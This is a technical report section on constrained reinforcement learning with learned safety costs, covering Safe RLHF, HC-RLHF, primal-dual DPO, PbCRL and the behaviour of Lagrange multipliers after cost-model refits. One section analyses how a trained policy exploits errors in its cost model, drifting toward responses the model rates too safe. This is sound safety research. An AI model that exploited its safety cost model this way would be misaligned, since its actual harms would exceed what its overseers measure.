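The margin from CVaR comes from randomness in the cost, so it remains even after the agent has learned the cost exactly. In the maze with a 15% guard probability, the short path costs an average of 4.7 over all episodes and 7.4 over the worst half, a margin of 2.7. This margin can hide an underestimated average, as a tightened budget would, but it doesn't grow when data are scarce. If the training data contain no encounters with the guard, the critics predict a cost of 2 for both the average and the worst half.

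Some of the theory carries over to CAL. Its dual update has the same form as before, so the final λ still bounds the total of the estimated excesses. To bound the true violation, C⁺ must also be at least the true cost on average, which nothing guarantees. That average must be over states the current policy visits, but CAL samples states from a buffer that earlier policies filled.

A designer can check the first condition as Wu and colleagues did, by running the current policy in test episodes and comparing its measured cost with C⁺. The check is easy to run in a simulator. On a real robot, the test episodes expose the robot to the hazards that the bound should help it avoid, and they provide little evidence about the next policy, which may visit states where the critics are less accurate.

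## Costs learned from demonstrations, labels and preferences

A cost critic trains on costs that the agent observes. When a cost can't be observed directly, as with the harmfulness of a chatbot's answer, people can still judge examples, and a cost model learns from their judgements to predict a cost for every state and action. Policy training then proceeds as before, with the cost model supplying Ĉ, but running the policy more often no longer corrects the estimate because every run gets its costs from the same model.

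### Fitting a cost to comparisons and labels

Most of this work concerns language models. The prompt x is the state, the response y is the action, and each episode has a single decision. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce responses with high predicted reward. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a separate cost model and a multiplier.

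Their annotators label a response safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank two responses to the same prompt separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, so they never have to weigh one against the other. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher on helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

The cost model C(x, y) learns from the harmlessness rankings through the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons:

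P(y is more harmful than y′) = σ(C(x, y) − C(x, y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

A difference of 2 means that annotators pick y as the more harmful response 88% of the time. Adding 5 to every cost changes none of these probabilities, so comparisons alone can't determine which responses are over a budget. The safe/unsafe labels supply the missing zero. Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the boundary, with cost 0, and treat each label as a comparison with it. The loss for a pair is

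−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where y₁ is the more harmful response and s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they require only that the average cost satisfy E[C] + d ≤ 0. In this report's notation, the budget is τ = −d. Training uses the two standard updates, and neither includes a bonus for error in the cost model.

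Under the label model, a response with cost 0 has a 50% chance of being labeled unsafe, and one with cost −3 has a 5% chance. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* lists a threshold of −3 for the model from the third round of Safe RLHF, which is equivalent to tightening a budget of 0 by 3.

An average can still hide a lot. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reinforcement learning step with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. Their method, C-DPO, uses learned reward and cost models to re-rank the responses in each pair by reward minus λ times cost, runs DPO on the result, and then updates λ. They scored five responses to each of 2,000 prompts with learned models, against a cost limit of 0:

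| Model | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of cost | Share above 0 if costs are normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first version | 0.39 | −11.64 | 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | 16.70 | 49% |

The last column is a rough calculation that treats the spread as a standard deviation. Liu and colleagues prefer λ = 0.4 because it gives the most reward of the settings that meet the limit, but by this calculation almost half of the responses at that setting are on the unsafe side. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean.

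### Costs inferred from demonstrations

Demonstrations can replace judgements when it is easier to show good behaviour than to rate it. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the designer knows the reward and has recordings of experts who maximize it within an unknown constraint. If the experts consistently avoid a high-reward route, the algorithm infers that the route violates the constraint.

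The method learns a feasibility φ between 0 and 1 for every trajectory and defines the cost as 1 − φ. It models experts as producing a trajectory with probability proportional to exp(β × reward) × φ, where β sets how closely they follow the reward. Training alternates between finding the best policy under the current φ and adjusting φ to make the demonstrations more likely.

The usual result is a single estimate of φ. Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, produce a pessimistic one. They interpret φ as the fraction of people who would judge a trajectory safe, and describe the uncertainty about that fraction with a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. A neural network compares the trajectory with each demonstration and outputs the distribution's two parameters, which act as counts of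 evidence for and against safety. The designer picks a confidence level, such as 90%, and the algorithm uses the value that φ exceeds with that confidence. One minus this value is an upper confidence bound on the cost:

| Evidence for safety (none against) | Average cost | Upper bound at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Each demonstration can add at most 1 to either count, so a few demonstrations can't produce a narrow margin. With too few, the constraint is so strict that the best policy it allows earns little reward. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues use this to test whether there are enough demonstrations. The designer sets a target reward and, if the policy falls short, collects more demonstrations and fits a looser constraint.

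The 90% confidence level is less reliable than the one in a count-based bound. The network learns how much weight to give each demonstration by making the demonstrations likely, which does not ensure that the bound holds 90% of the time. The method also assumes that the experts are optimal and obey the constraint. The learned constraint becomes too strict if an expert avoids a harmless route out of habit, and too loose if an expert sometimes breaks the rule.

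### HC-RLHF: a margin in training and a test before release

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, give Safe RLHF a statistical guarantee. Their algorithm, HC-RLHF, starts from the same kind of data, with separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fits a reward model and a cost model. It then

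1. splits the prompts into a training set and a held-out set;
2. trains the language model to maximize reward while an inflated upper bound on its average cost stays within τ;
3. samples the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model, and computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost;
4. returns the model if this bound is at most τ, and otherwise returns "No Solution Found".

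In the last case the designer can go back to the original model.

The constraint in step 2 is

mean(C) + K · std(C) ≤ τ, with K = 4t_B/√B + 2t_n/√n.

Here B is the batch size, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t_B and t_n are the corresponding quantiles of Student's t-distribution at confidence 1 − δ. The standard deviation is across responses, so this margin shrinks with more samples. It covers a different error from the margin in CAL, which uses the standard deviation across critics and shrinks when they agree. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment, and included them because training checks the constraint repeatedly and would otherwise tend to find models that look safe by luck.

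For example, with δ = 0.1, batches of 64 and 4,000 held-out prompts, K is about 0.69. If the costs have a standard deviation of 10, training has to push the average cost 6.9 below τ, while the final test adds a margin of only 0.2. Step 2 therefore tightens the budget to make a pass in step 4 likely, but the guarantee doesn't depend on step 2.

Both the policy update and the dual update use the inflated cost. In the policy update, this has a side effect. The gradient of the standard deviation penalizes responses far from the average in either direction, so the penalty on a response is proportional to

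C + K (C − mean)²/(2 std).

With K = 0.69, this expression is smallest at 1.45 standard deviations below the mean, so lowering the cost of a response that is already safer than that raises the penalty.

The bound in step 3 is mean + t_n · std/√n. OptPess-LP chose its policy using the same data it used to estimate costs, so its bound had to hold for every policy at once. HC-RLHF tests one finished model on prompts not used in training, so it needs no union bound. The guarantee weakens if a designer keeps retraining and retesting after failures, even with fresh test prompts each time. At δ = 0.1, if ten candidates are each slightly unsafe, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 65%.

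### What the guarantee covers

According to the theorem in Chittepu and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ, HC-RLHF returns either no model or a model whose expected learned cost is at most τ. The printed algorithm compares the bound on the average cost with 0, so when τ is negative, the theorem requires subtracting τ from the costs first. The proof assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a good approximation for thousands of responses, and that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test.

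The probability refers to the whole procedure. It doesn't mean that 90% of the models that pass are safe. If training produced only unsafe models, the test would reject at least 90% of them, and every model that passed would be unsafe.

The guarantee also covers only the learned cost. Step 3 bounds the error from sampling a limited number of prompts and responses but assumes the cost model is correct. Suppose the average learned cost on 4,000 held-out responses is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 10. Adding a margin of 0.2 for sampling error gives an upper bound of −0.3, so the model passes at τ = 0. If the cost model rates these responses 1.0 too low on average, their true average cost is 0.5. Testing 400,000 responses would reduce the margin to 0.02, but the unsafe model would still pass.

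Another weakness of HC-RLHF's cost model is that the data don't fix its zero point. Chittepu and colleagues leave out the safe/unsafe terms of the Safe RLHF loss, which they describe as artificially inflating and deflating costs, but those terms fixed the zero. With comparisons alone, adding 3 to every cost leaves the fit to the data unchanged, yet it raises an average cost of −2 to 1, which turns a pass into a failure at a threshold of 0. The meaning of that threshold then depends on details of how the network was trained. Safety labels on even a modest sample of responses could restore the zero.

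The HC-RLHF experiments use three language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The first experiment checked the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training prompts, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every run passed its safety test, and a large held-out set confirmed each result. Zero failures in 30 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, so the result fits the theorem, but no run produced an unsafe model for the test to reject. The second experiment used 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 test prompts and one run per threshold. HC-RLHF met every threshold from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. Both experiments used the learned cost to measure safety.

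GPT-4 provided a more independent comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model:

| Prompts and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety prompts from eight categories, overall | 27.7% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
| 100 unseen prompts, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| 100 unseen prompts, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |

The percentages in the first row correspond to 23 wins and 14 losses on 83 prompts, which could easily be chance. The harmlessness result is borderline, and only the helpfulness result is clear. It is surprising that a stricter safety constraint would mainly improve helpfulness, but the judge may rate safer answers as more helpful when the prompts are sensitive. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* suggests the same explanation for a similar pattern in its GPT-4 scores.

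### Which sign the bonus takes in primal-dual DPO

The algorithm in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, PD-DPO, doesn't fit a cost model as a separate network. It relies on a formula for the best policy at a given λ when training penalizes moving away from a reference model π_ref:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r(y) − λC(y))/β),

where β is the strength of that penalty. Let π_r be the policy for λ = 0, which ordinary DPO can train from helpfulness comparisons. Dividing one formula by the other gives

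C(y) = (β/λ) log(π_r(y)/π(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

A response's cost can therefore be inferred from how much less often the constrained policy produces it. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, if one response costs 0.1 more than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of 7.4. PD-DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains π directly on the harmlessness comparisons. This requires two language models instead of a reward model, a cost model and a language model.

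The unknown constant doesn't matter in a comparison, but the dual update needs an absolute cost. The theoretical version gets it from repeated human labels on the current policy's responses. If 80% of annotators call a response unsafe, its estimated cost is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. A unanimous vote would give an infinite estimate, so each response needs many labels.

PD-DPO adds no bonus to either the reward or the cost. A second algorithm, O-PD-DPO, collects new comparisons during training and does use bonuses. The policy that it aims for is

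π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp((r̂ + b_r − λ(Ĉ − b_c))/β),

where b_r and b_c are large for responses that the comparisons cover poorly. It adds a bonus to the reward and subtracts one from the cost, so it is optimistic about both, for the same reason as the optimistic algorithms described earlier. The bonus has the same form as the one for linear features, but with a separate feature for every pair of prompt and response. Language models have far too many possible responses for that. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ sequences of ten tokens. The reported experiments use the version without bonuses.

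Neither algorithm guarantees zero violation. Both return a uniform mixture of the policies from K rounds, and the bound on its violation shrinks as K and the number of labels grow. For PD-DPO, the bound also contains a term that measures how well the comparisons cover the trained policies' responses, and the violation can be large if coverage is poor. O-PD-DPO removes this term by collecting comparisons on its own responses.

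Because the human labels in the dual update are expensive, the experiments either fix λ or update it with a released cost model. In the second version, training uses one released cost model and evaluation uses another, and the results are sensitive to the threshold. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.4 moved the average cost under the evaluation model from 4.5 to −2.5. At the chosen threshold of 1.495, the harmlessness and helpfulness scores were −3.0 and −10.0, compared with 10.6 and 0.1 for a fixed λ of 3 on the same test set. These figures appear to conflict with the claim that updating λ improves the results.

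### Right rankings, wrong average

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) work mostly with robots, and people compare whole trajectories and label each as safe or unsafe. They identify an error that can affect a cost model even when it ranks and labels every trajectory correctly. The budget limits the average cost, so the size of each cost matters as well as the order.

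Suppose the budget is 20. Nine trajectories cost 10 each and one, in which a collision leads to others, costs 130. The average is 22, so the policy is over budget. A cost model that gives each safe trajectory −2 and the bad one 5 ranks and classifies them correctly, but the average learned cost is −1.3, which is below the learned budget of 0. Further training would raise the 5 very little, because the model already assigns that trajectory a 99.3% chance of being unsafe.

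Li and colleagues' algorithm, PbCRL, adds a margin m, called a dead zone, to the loss for unsafe trajectories. The loss uses σ(C − m) instead of σ(C), so an unsafe trajectory needs a cost higher by m to get the same loss. They prove that the margin makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier, but not that the tail matches the true one. The average learned cost rises by roughly m times the share of unsafe trajectories, so the correction is strongest when violations are common. In the example, m = 1 raises the average only from −1.3 to −1.2.

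PbCRL fits a single cost model, with no ensemble or distribution over possible costs, and uses the same margin m for familiar and unfamiliar trajectories, so the dead zone is not a confidence bound. More data don't automatically shrink the margin. During training, people occasionally label a small batch of the current policy's trajectories, and the algorithm adjusts m to bring the predicted share of unsafe trajectories closer to the labelled share. Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no mistakes.

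They compared PbCRL with PPO-BT, which uses Safe RLHF's way of learning the cost, and with a Lagrangian method that sees the true cost. The table shows the true cost averaged over five seeds, with the reward in brackets:

| Task (budget) | True cost known | PbCRL | PPO-BT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | 20.7 (23.5) | 18.5 (23.4) | 27.0 (24.3) |
| Push (35) | 36.2 (4.8) | 34.9 (3.2) | 41.9 (4.1) |
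| Button (40) | 38.3 (9.0) | 37.5 (8.7) | 50.8 (9.0) |

PPO-BT exceeded the budget by 20% to 35% on these navigation tasks, although its multiplier had converged and its learned constraint appeared satisfied. The gap was much smaller on three tasks with speed limits, and PPO-BT stayed within budget on one of them. Training PPO-BT on a stricter threshold also lowered its true cost, but with a worse trade-off against reward. A designer who learns the constraint from labels would also lack a true threshold for calibrating the tightening.

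### How a policy exploits its cost model

Like a cost critic, a cost model tends to be too low for the actions that the policy picks, even if it has no average error on its labelled data. The formula for the best policy makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. Write the learned cost as the true cost plus an error e. The policy's preference for a response then contains the factor

exp(−λe/β),

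which is larger for responses with a negative error. Suppose that, among the reference model's responses, e is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and is unrelated to the true cost and the reward. Among the trained policy's responses, e is still normal with standard deviation s, but its mean is −λs²/β.

With s = 0.1, β = 0.1 and λ = 2, the mean error is −0.2, so if the learned cost exactly meets the budget, the true cost exceeds it by 0.2. Adding a margin of 1.64s to the learned cost gives a bound that covers the true cost for 95% of the reference model's responses. The same bound covers 36% of the trained policy's responses, and less than 1% at λ = 4. The cost model is unchanged, but training has moved the policy toward responses where the bound fails, and a larger λ moves it further. A fixed penalty weight, as in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), produces the same shift as a λ of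 that size.

Real errors are neither normal nor independent of the true cost, and training stops well short of the ideal policy, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but not its size. A larger β limits the damage by keeping the policy near the reference model, but it also reduces reward. Adding a constant margin or tightening the budget in the policy update doesn't change which responses the policy favors. To change this, the margin has to be larger for responses that the labels cover poorly, and it has to be added to the cost, whereas O-PD-DPO subtracts it.

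HC-RLHF's held-out test doesn't catch this kind of error. The prompts are new, but the policy's responses exploit the same cost model that scores them. *BeaverTails* (2023) reported lower costs after Safe RLHF training, but it also measured them with a fixed learned cost model, so the drop may partly reflect exploitation of that model. Human labels on the held-out responses would avoid the problem. With 4,000 labels and δ = 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound on the true share of unsafe responses only 1.7 percentage points above the observed share.

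PbCRL provides some direct evidence that a cost model fitted only to offline data can lead a policy to exceed its budget. Li and colleagues trained one version with such a model and another that also used labels on the policy's own trajectories. On the Goal task, with a budget of 20, the true cost was 22.7 with offline data alone and 18.5 with the extra labels. On Push, with a budget of 35, it was 37.5 with offline data alone and 34.9 with the extra labels. The offline version earned more reward on both tasks, as we would expect from a policy that exceeds its budget. The evidence is limited because the extra labels also adjusted the dead zone, and because the spread across seeds on Push was larger than the difference between the two versions.

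Safe RLHF also collects labels on the model's own output, in three rounds starting from Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. In each round, the current model generated responses, crowdworkers labelled them, and Dai and colleagues fitted new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model to find prompts that still led to harmful answers. Human evaluators judged the final model more helpful and more harmless than the original. Each new cost model corrects errors that the previous policy had learned to exploit, but it can also change the scale and zero point of the cost used to update the multiplier.

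## What the multiplier does when the cost model is refitted

When a new cost model replaces an old one during training, the multiplier λ keeps its value. The environment and every policy's true cost are unchanged, but the new estimates usually require a different λ. Until the dual update reaches that value, the agent optimizes against the new cost estimates with a multiplier that doesn't yet match them. The same happens when retraining shifts a cost critic's predictions.

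### Gradual changes and jumps

The best λ in the two-action example is 0.8 divided by the gap between the estimated costs of B and A, so it changes whenever that gap changes.

A shrinking bonus changes the gap slowly. Suppose only B has a bonus, which falls from 0.11 after 1,600 plays to 0.03 after 25,600, as in the earlier table of margins. The best λ rises from 1.32 to 1.52 over those 24,000 plays. With η = 0.01, the estimated excesses must add up to 20 to raise λ by 0.2, an average of less than 0.001 per episode. λ can follow this change with almost no lag.

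A refit changes the gap in one step. The table shows where training settles after several refits, starting from correct estimates:

| What the refit changes | Best λ | Probability of B | Estimated cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B's cost rises to 0.8 | 1.14 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| B's cost falls to 0.45 | 2.29 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Both costs rise by 0.1 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
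| Both costs and the budget halve | 3.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

As with a bonus on B, raising B's estimated cost lowers the best λ. The third row is the dangerous case because the agent plays B 86% of the time at a true cost of 0.53, while the estimated cost is exactly 0.40. λ has also risen, which would look like stricter enforcement on a training plot. In the last row, only the units change, but λ has to double.

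### λ is a sum over the old model's estimates

λ is a running total of past excesses, so, as Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024), in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, point out, it is large after a long period over budget. Right after a refit, every term in that total comes from the old model.

Rescoring old episodes with the new cost model does not repair λ. Suppose the agent has played B 60% of the time for 1,000 episodes, and the refit raises B's cost to 0.8. Each old episode now has an estimated excess of 0.12, and with η = 0.5 the recomputed sum puts λ at about 62, when the best value is 1.14. The sum gives a suitable λ only if the policy responds to λ as it accumulates, and the policy in the old episodes was not responding to the new costs.

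The telescoping bound on the signed total still holds after a refit, but its estimation error then includes the errors of every model used in training so far.

### A policy that responds at once and one that responds slowly

Suppose η = 0.5 and training has settled at λ = 1.6 with B played 60% of the time. Refitting B's cost to 0.8 makes A the better choice. If the policy update always picks the best action, the agent plays A four times while λ falls to 1.45, 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00. It then repeats a seven-episode cycle in which it plays B three times, which gives the 43% in the table above.

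A refit of B's cost to 0.45 makes B the better choice, with an estimated excess of only 0.05 per play. λ rises by 0.025 per episode, so the agent plays B 28 times in a row before λ passes 2.29. Over those episodes, the estimated excess is 1.4 but the true excess is 5.6. The lag after the understated cost is seven times longer because the error that makes the policy unsafe also reduces the estimated excess that raises λ. With η = 0.01, the agent would play B about 1,370 times, for a true excess of about 274.

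For the slow policy, let the probability of B move by 0.05 per episode towards whichever action scores higher at the current λ:

| Episodes since refit | B at 0.8: λ, fast policy | λ, slow policy | Probability of B, slow policy | B at 0.45: λ, fast policy | λ, slow policy | Probability of B, slow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 1.68 | 0.45 | 1.68 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
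| 11 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.05 | 1.88 | 1.63 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 2.05 | 1.81 | 1.00 |
| 26 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.00 |
| 38 | 1.15 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 2.31 | 1.00 |

After the refit to 0.8, the slow policy's λ first rises, even though the best λ is now lower. This happens because the policy still plays B more than half the time, which is over budget under the new model. The rise helps at first by moving the policy away from B. But λ is still far above 1.14 when the probability of B reaches its new target of 43%, so the policy overshoots to 5%. λ then falls too far, and the true cost exceeds the budget of 0.4 from episode 23 to episode 29, peaking at 0.5. A refit that overstates the cost has therefore caused violations of the true budget, three weeks later if the agent runs one episode a day. The swings repeat every 30 episodes.

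After the refit to 0.45, λ falls for five episodes, and the probability of B reaches 1 and stays there for 31 episodes. λ passes 2.29 after 38 episodes, and the policy then settles near 86%.

A refit can cause temporary violations even if it makes the model exactly right. Suppose λ has settled at 1.14 under the overstated cost of 0.8, and a new model gives the correct 0.6. The penalty on B is now too low to deter the fast policy, which plays B five times in a row at a true cost of 0.6. The same thing happens when a pessimistic margin vanishes in one step, for example because retraining has brought an ensemble of critics into agreement.

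### Swings of λ in real training runs

Swings like those of the slow policy are common even without refits. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw cost oscillations or overshoot that settled slowly in most tasks of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards. λ peaked a quarter of a cycle after the cost did. In the table above, λ peaks seven episodes after the probability of B, which is also about a quarter of the 30-episode cycle. The ordinary dual update is an integral controller, which responds only to the accumulated error, and engineers know this pattern from such controllers.

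*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same diagnosis, that λ lags behind rapid changes in the policy's safety, and adds that the problem gets worse if a neural network produces a separate multiplier for every state. The network can spread a penalty from a hazard to safe states nearby, or lose a valid penalty when the policy changes which states it visits.

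The multiplier behaves less dramatically in other runs. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the multipliers grew during training. The agent at first violated the constraints to follow the power demand, but later respected them. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* plots λ over 20 training steps for a language model. λ rises while the cost exceeds the threshold and falls afterwards. The run uses only one cost model and is too short to show whether λ settles.

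None of these traces includes a refit, and neither do the PID control experiments below, where the simulator supplied the costs. Published measurements of λ before and after a refit are hard to find, so much of the case for or against each remedy must come from small examples and tests designed for other purposes.

### PID control of λ

Stooke and colleagues replaced the integral rule with

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂),

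where Δ is the current estimated excess, I is the running sum of excesses (never below zero), and ∂ is the rise in estimated cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary dual update. The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost is too high and lowers it as soon as the cost comes down, without waiting for the sum to change. This damps the swings.

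In the slow-policy example, a proportional term with K_P = 2 and the same integral rate works well after the refit to 0.8. The probability of B never falls below 20%, and from episode 16 it stays between 40% and 50%. There is no later violation. After the refit to 0.45, the same term barely helps because it is proportional to the estimated excess, which is at most 0.05. λ passes 2.29 after 34 episodes instead of 38, and the true cost still settles at 0.53.

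When a refit raises B's estimated cost to 0.8, the estimated cost of an unchanged policy jumps from 0.40 to 0.52, and the controller's derivative term responds as if the policy had suddenly changed. A simple fix is to score the latest batch with the new model and use the result as the previous cost.

The evidence on PID control is mixed. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments, the proportional term reduced the total amount by which cost exceeded its limit in all four tasks where they varied K_I over a wide range, except at the highest values of K_I. A larger K_I also removed the swings, but it made λ fluctuate so much that reward fell. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. On its car-navigation task, PID control had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83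 against 64).

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues ran the largest comparison, with 2,480 runs on eight tasks, in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They first trained policies at 25 fixed values of λ to map the trade-off between reward and cost. Then they compared the best fixed value for each cost limit with the ordinary dual update and with PID control, using ten seeds each. No method was consistently best. Four of the tasks were navigation tasks, each tested at two cost limits. In these eight cases, the average cost exceeded the limit four times with the fixed λ, three times with the ordinary update and four times with PID control. The ordinary update exceeded the limit by less than 2 each time, whereas PID control reached a cost of 27.5 on one task with a limit of 10.

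This result is weak evidence about damping, however. Spoor and colleagues set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero. If the gains apply to raw episode costs, as in their formula, an excess of 10 changes λ by only 0.001 through the proportional term, while useful values of λ lie between 0.1 and 10. Stooke and colleagues used a K_P of 0.25 or 1. So the comparison seems to have tested a slow integral controller, and the high costs look like a result of lag. The comparison does show that the performance of PID control depends heavily on the gains. *CSPO* (2026) notes more generally that PID control reduces oscillation but adds hyperparameters to tune.

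In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence. Their controller estimates everything that disturbs the cost, such as noise and changes in the policy, as a single quantity and cancels it. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and moves smoothly to the limit. In the most favourable cases, they report reductions of 74% in the rate of violations and 89% in their size. One could restart the moving target at each refit, but if the new estimate is above budget, this would let the estimated cost exceed the limit for a while, contrary to the aim of a pessimistic estimate. Their stability condition also assumes that outside disturbances change at a bounded rate, whereas a refit changes the cost estimate in a single step.

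### Caps and resets

A cap limits how far λ can grow under a bad cost model, but λ may still fall too slowly after the model is corrected. *Autonomous Adaptive Solver Selection for Chemistry Integration via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps λ at 100 to prevent unbounded growth. It uses a dual step of 0.001 and tolerates an average violation of 0.0001, so if the measured violation is never negative, λ can fall by at most 0.0000001 per update. If a faulty model had driven λ to 100, a corrected model would not bring it down within any realistic run.

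A cap based on the old model can also be too low for the new one. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the violation that contains the term

max(0, Δ/L − slack),

where L is the cap and Δ is the most reward that any policy can gain over the strictly safe one. In the example, Δ is 0.8 and A's slack is 0.3. A cap of 1.6 is just enough to match the best λ under the correct model, but the term is then 0.2, which is the excess of "always B". After the refit to 0.45, the agent does play B all the time, because λ can't rise to 2.29. A cap of at least Δ/slack, about 2.7, makes the term zero and leaves room for this refit. If a refit raises A's estimated cost, the slack shrinks and the cap has to be computed again.

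Resetting λ to zero discards the old model's history, but also the protection λ provided. With η = 0.5, the fast policy would play B six times after the refit to 0.8. After the refit to 0.45, it would play B 92 times, compared with 28 if it had kept λ at 1.6. Sohrabi and colleagues discuss dual restarts, a related method that resets a multiplier to zero once its constraint is strictly satisfied. They argue that it is unsuitable in general because a noisy estimate can wrongly show the constraint as satisfied. A refit that understates the cost produces the same error without noise. Resetting λ to another value requires knowing a good one. The documentation of OmniSafe, a safe reinforcement learning library, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that a high initial λ can reduce reward and a low one can lead to constraint violations.

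Yu and colleagues avoid the history altogether by computing λ from the latest batch of trajectories:

λ = β (c + m − τ), limited to the range from 0 to the cap.

Here c is the average cost, m is an average that gives more weight to trajectories with a high reward after the penalty, and β is a constant. If the agent scores the batch with the new model, λ contains no old estimates, but β is then out of date. At the optimum of the original example, A and B have the same penalized reward, so m equals c and β must be 4 to give λ = 1.6. If β stays at 4 after the refit to 0.45, "always B" gives λ = 4 × (0.45 + 0.45 − 0.4) = 2.0, which is below 2.29, so the agent keeps playing B. The method tracked the constraint well in tests on simulated robots and first-person video games, but the environment supplied the cost.

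### Rescaling λ and normalizing the cost

If a refit only changes units, λ can be corrected exactly. When all costs and the budget halve, λ should double. If λ is not doubled, the fast policy plays B 32 times before λ rises from 1.6 to 3.2. The step size η should also quadruple, because the excesses are half as large and λ has to move twice as far.

Real refits are rarely so simple, but an engineer can estimate a conversion factor by scoring the same trajectories or responses with both models. In the example, the refit to 0.8 widens the gap between A and B from 0.5 to 0.7, a factor of 1.4, and dividing 1.6 by 1.4 gives the correct λ of 1.14. With more actions, rescaling is only approximate. Suppose the agent mixes B with the third action D (reward 0.5, cost 0.2), so the best λ is 1.25. If a refit raises D's cost to 0.3, the gap between B and D shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3, and rescaling gives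 1.67. The best λ is 1.6, because the agent should now mix A and B and stop using D.

Stooke and colleagues proposed a normalization that does this conversion continuously. They multiply the cost gradient by

(size of the reward gradient) / (size of the cost gradient),

so that at λ = 1 reward and cost have equal influence on the policy update. In the two-action example the reward gradient with respect to the probability of B is 0.8 and the cost gradient is the gap in estimated cost. The two cancel at λ = 1 whatever the gap is, so the best λ is 1 before and after every refit. They tested the method by scaling the rewards of a navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10. Without it, the three runs differed greatly, and with it they were nearly identical. The scale was constant within each run, so this is only indirect evidence about a jump in the middle of training. However, the paper does note that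 the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within a run.

Another option is to divide the excess by a fixed scale before the dual update. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides by the largest budget in the environment's range. This lets one step size work for different budgets, but the scale may be out of date after a refit.

Normalization removes the lag in λ but does not change the equilibrium. After the refit to 0.45, the agent still ends up playing B 86% of the time.

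### Freezing the model while λ settles

The classical convergence result for Lagrangian methods, which Spoor and colleagues summarize, requires the policy to learn on a faster time scale than λ. By the same logic, a cost model that keeps changing should change more slowly than λ. In the example, refits of the fast policy's cost model should be at least 28 episodes apart, or about 1,400 if η = 0.01.

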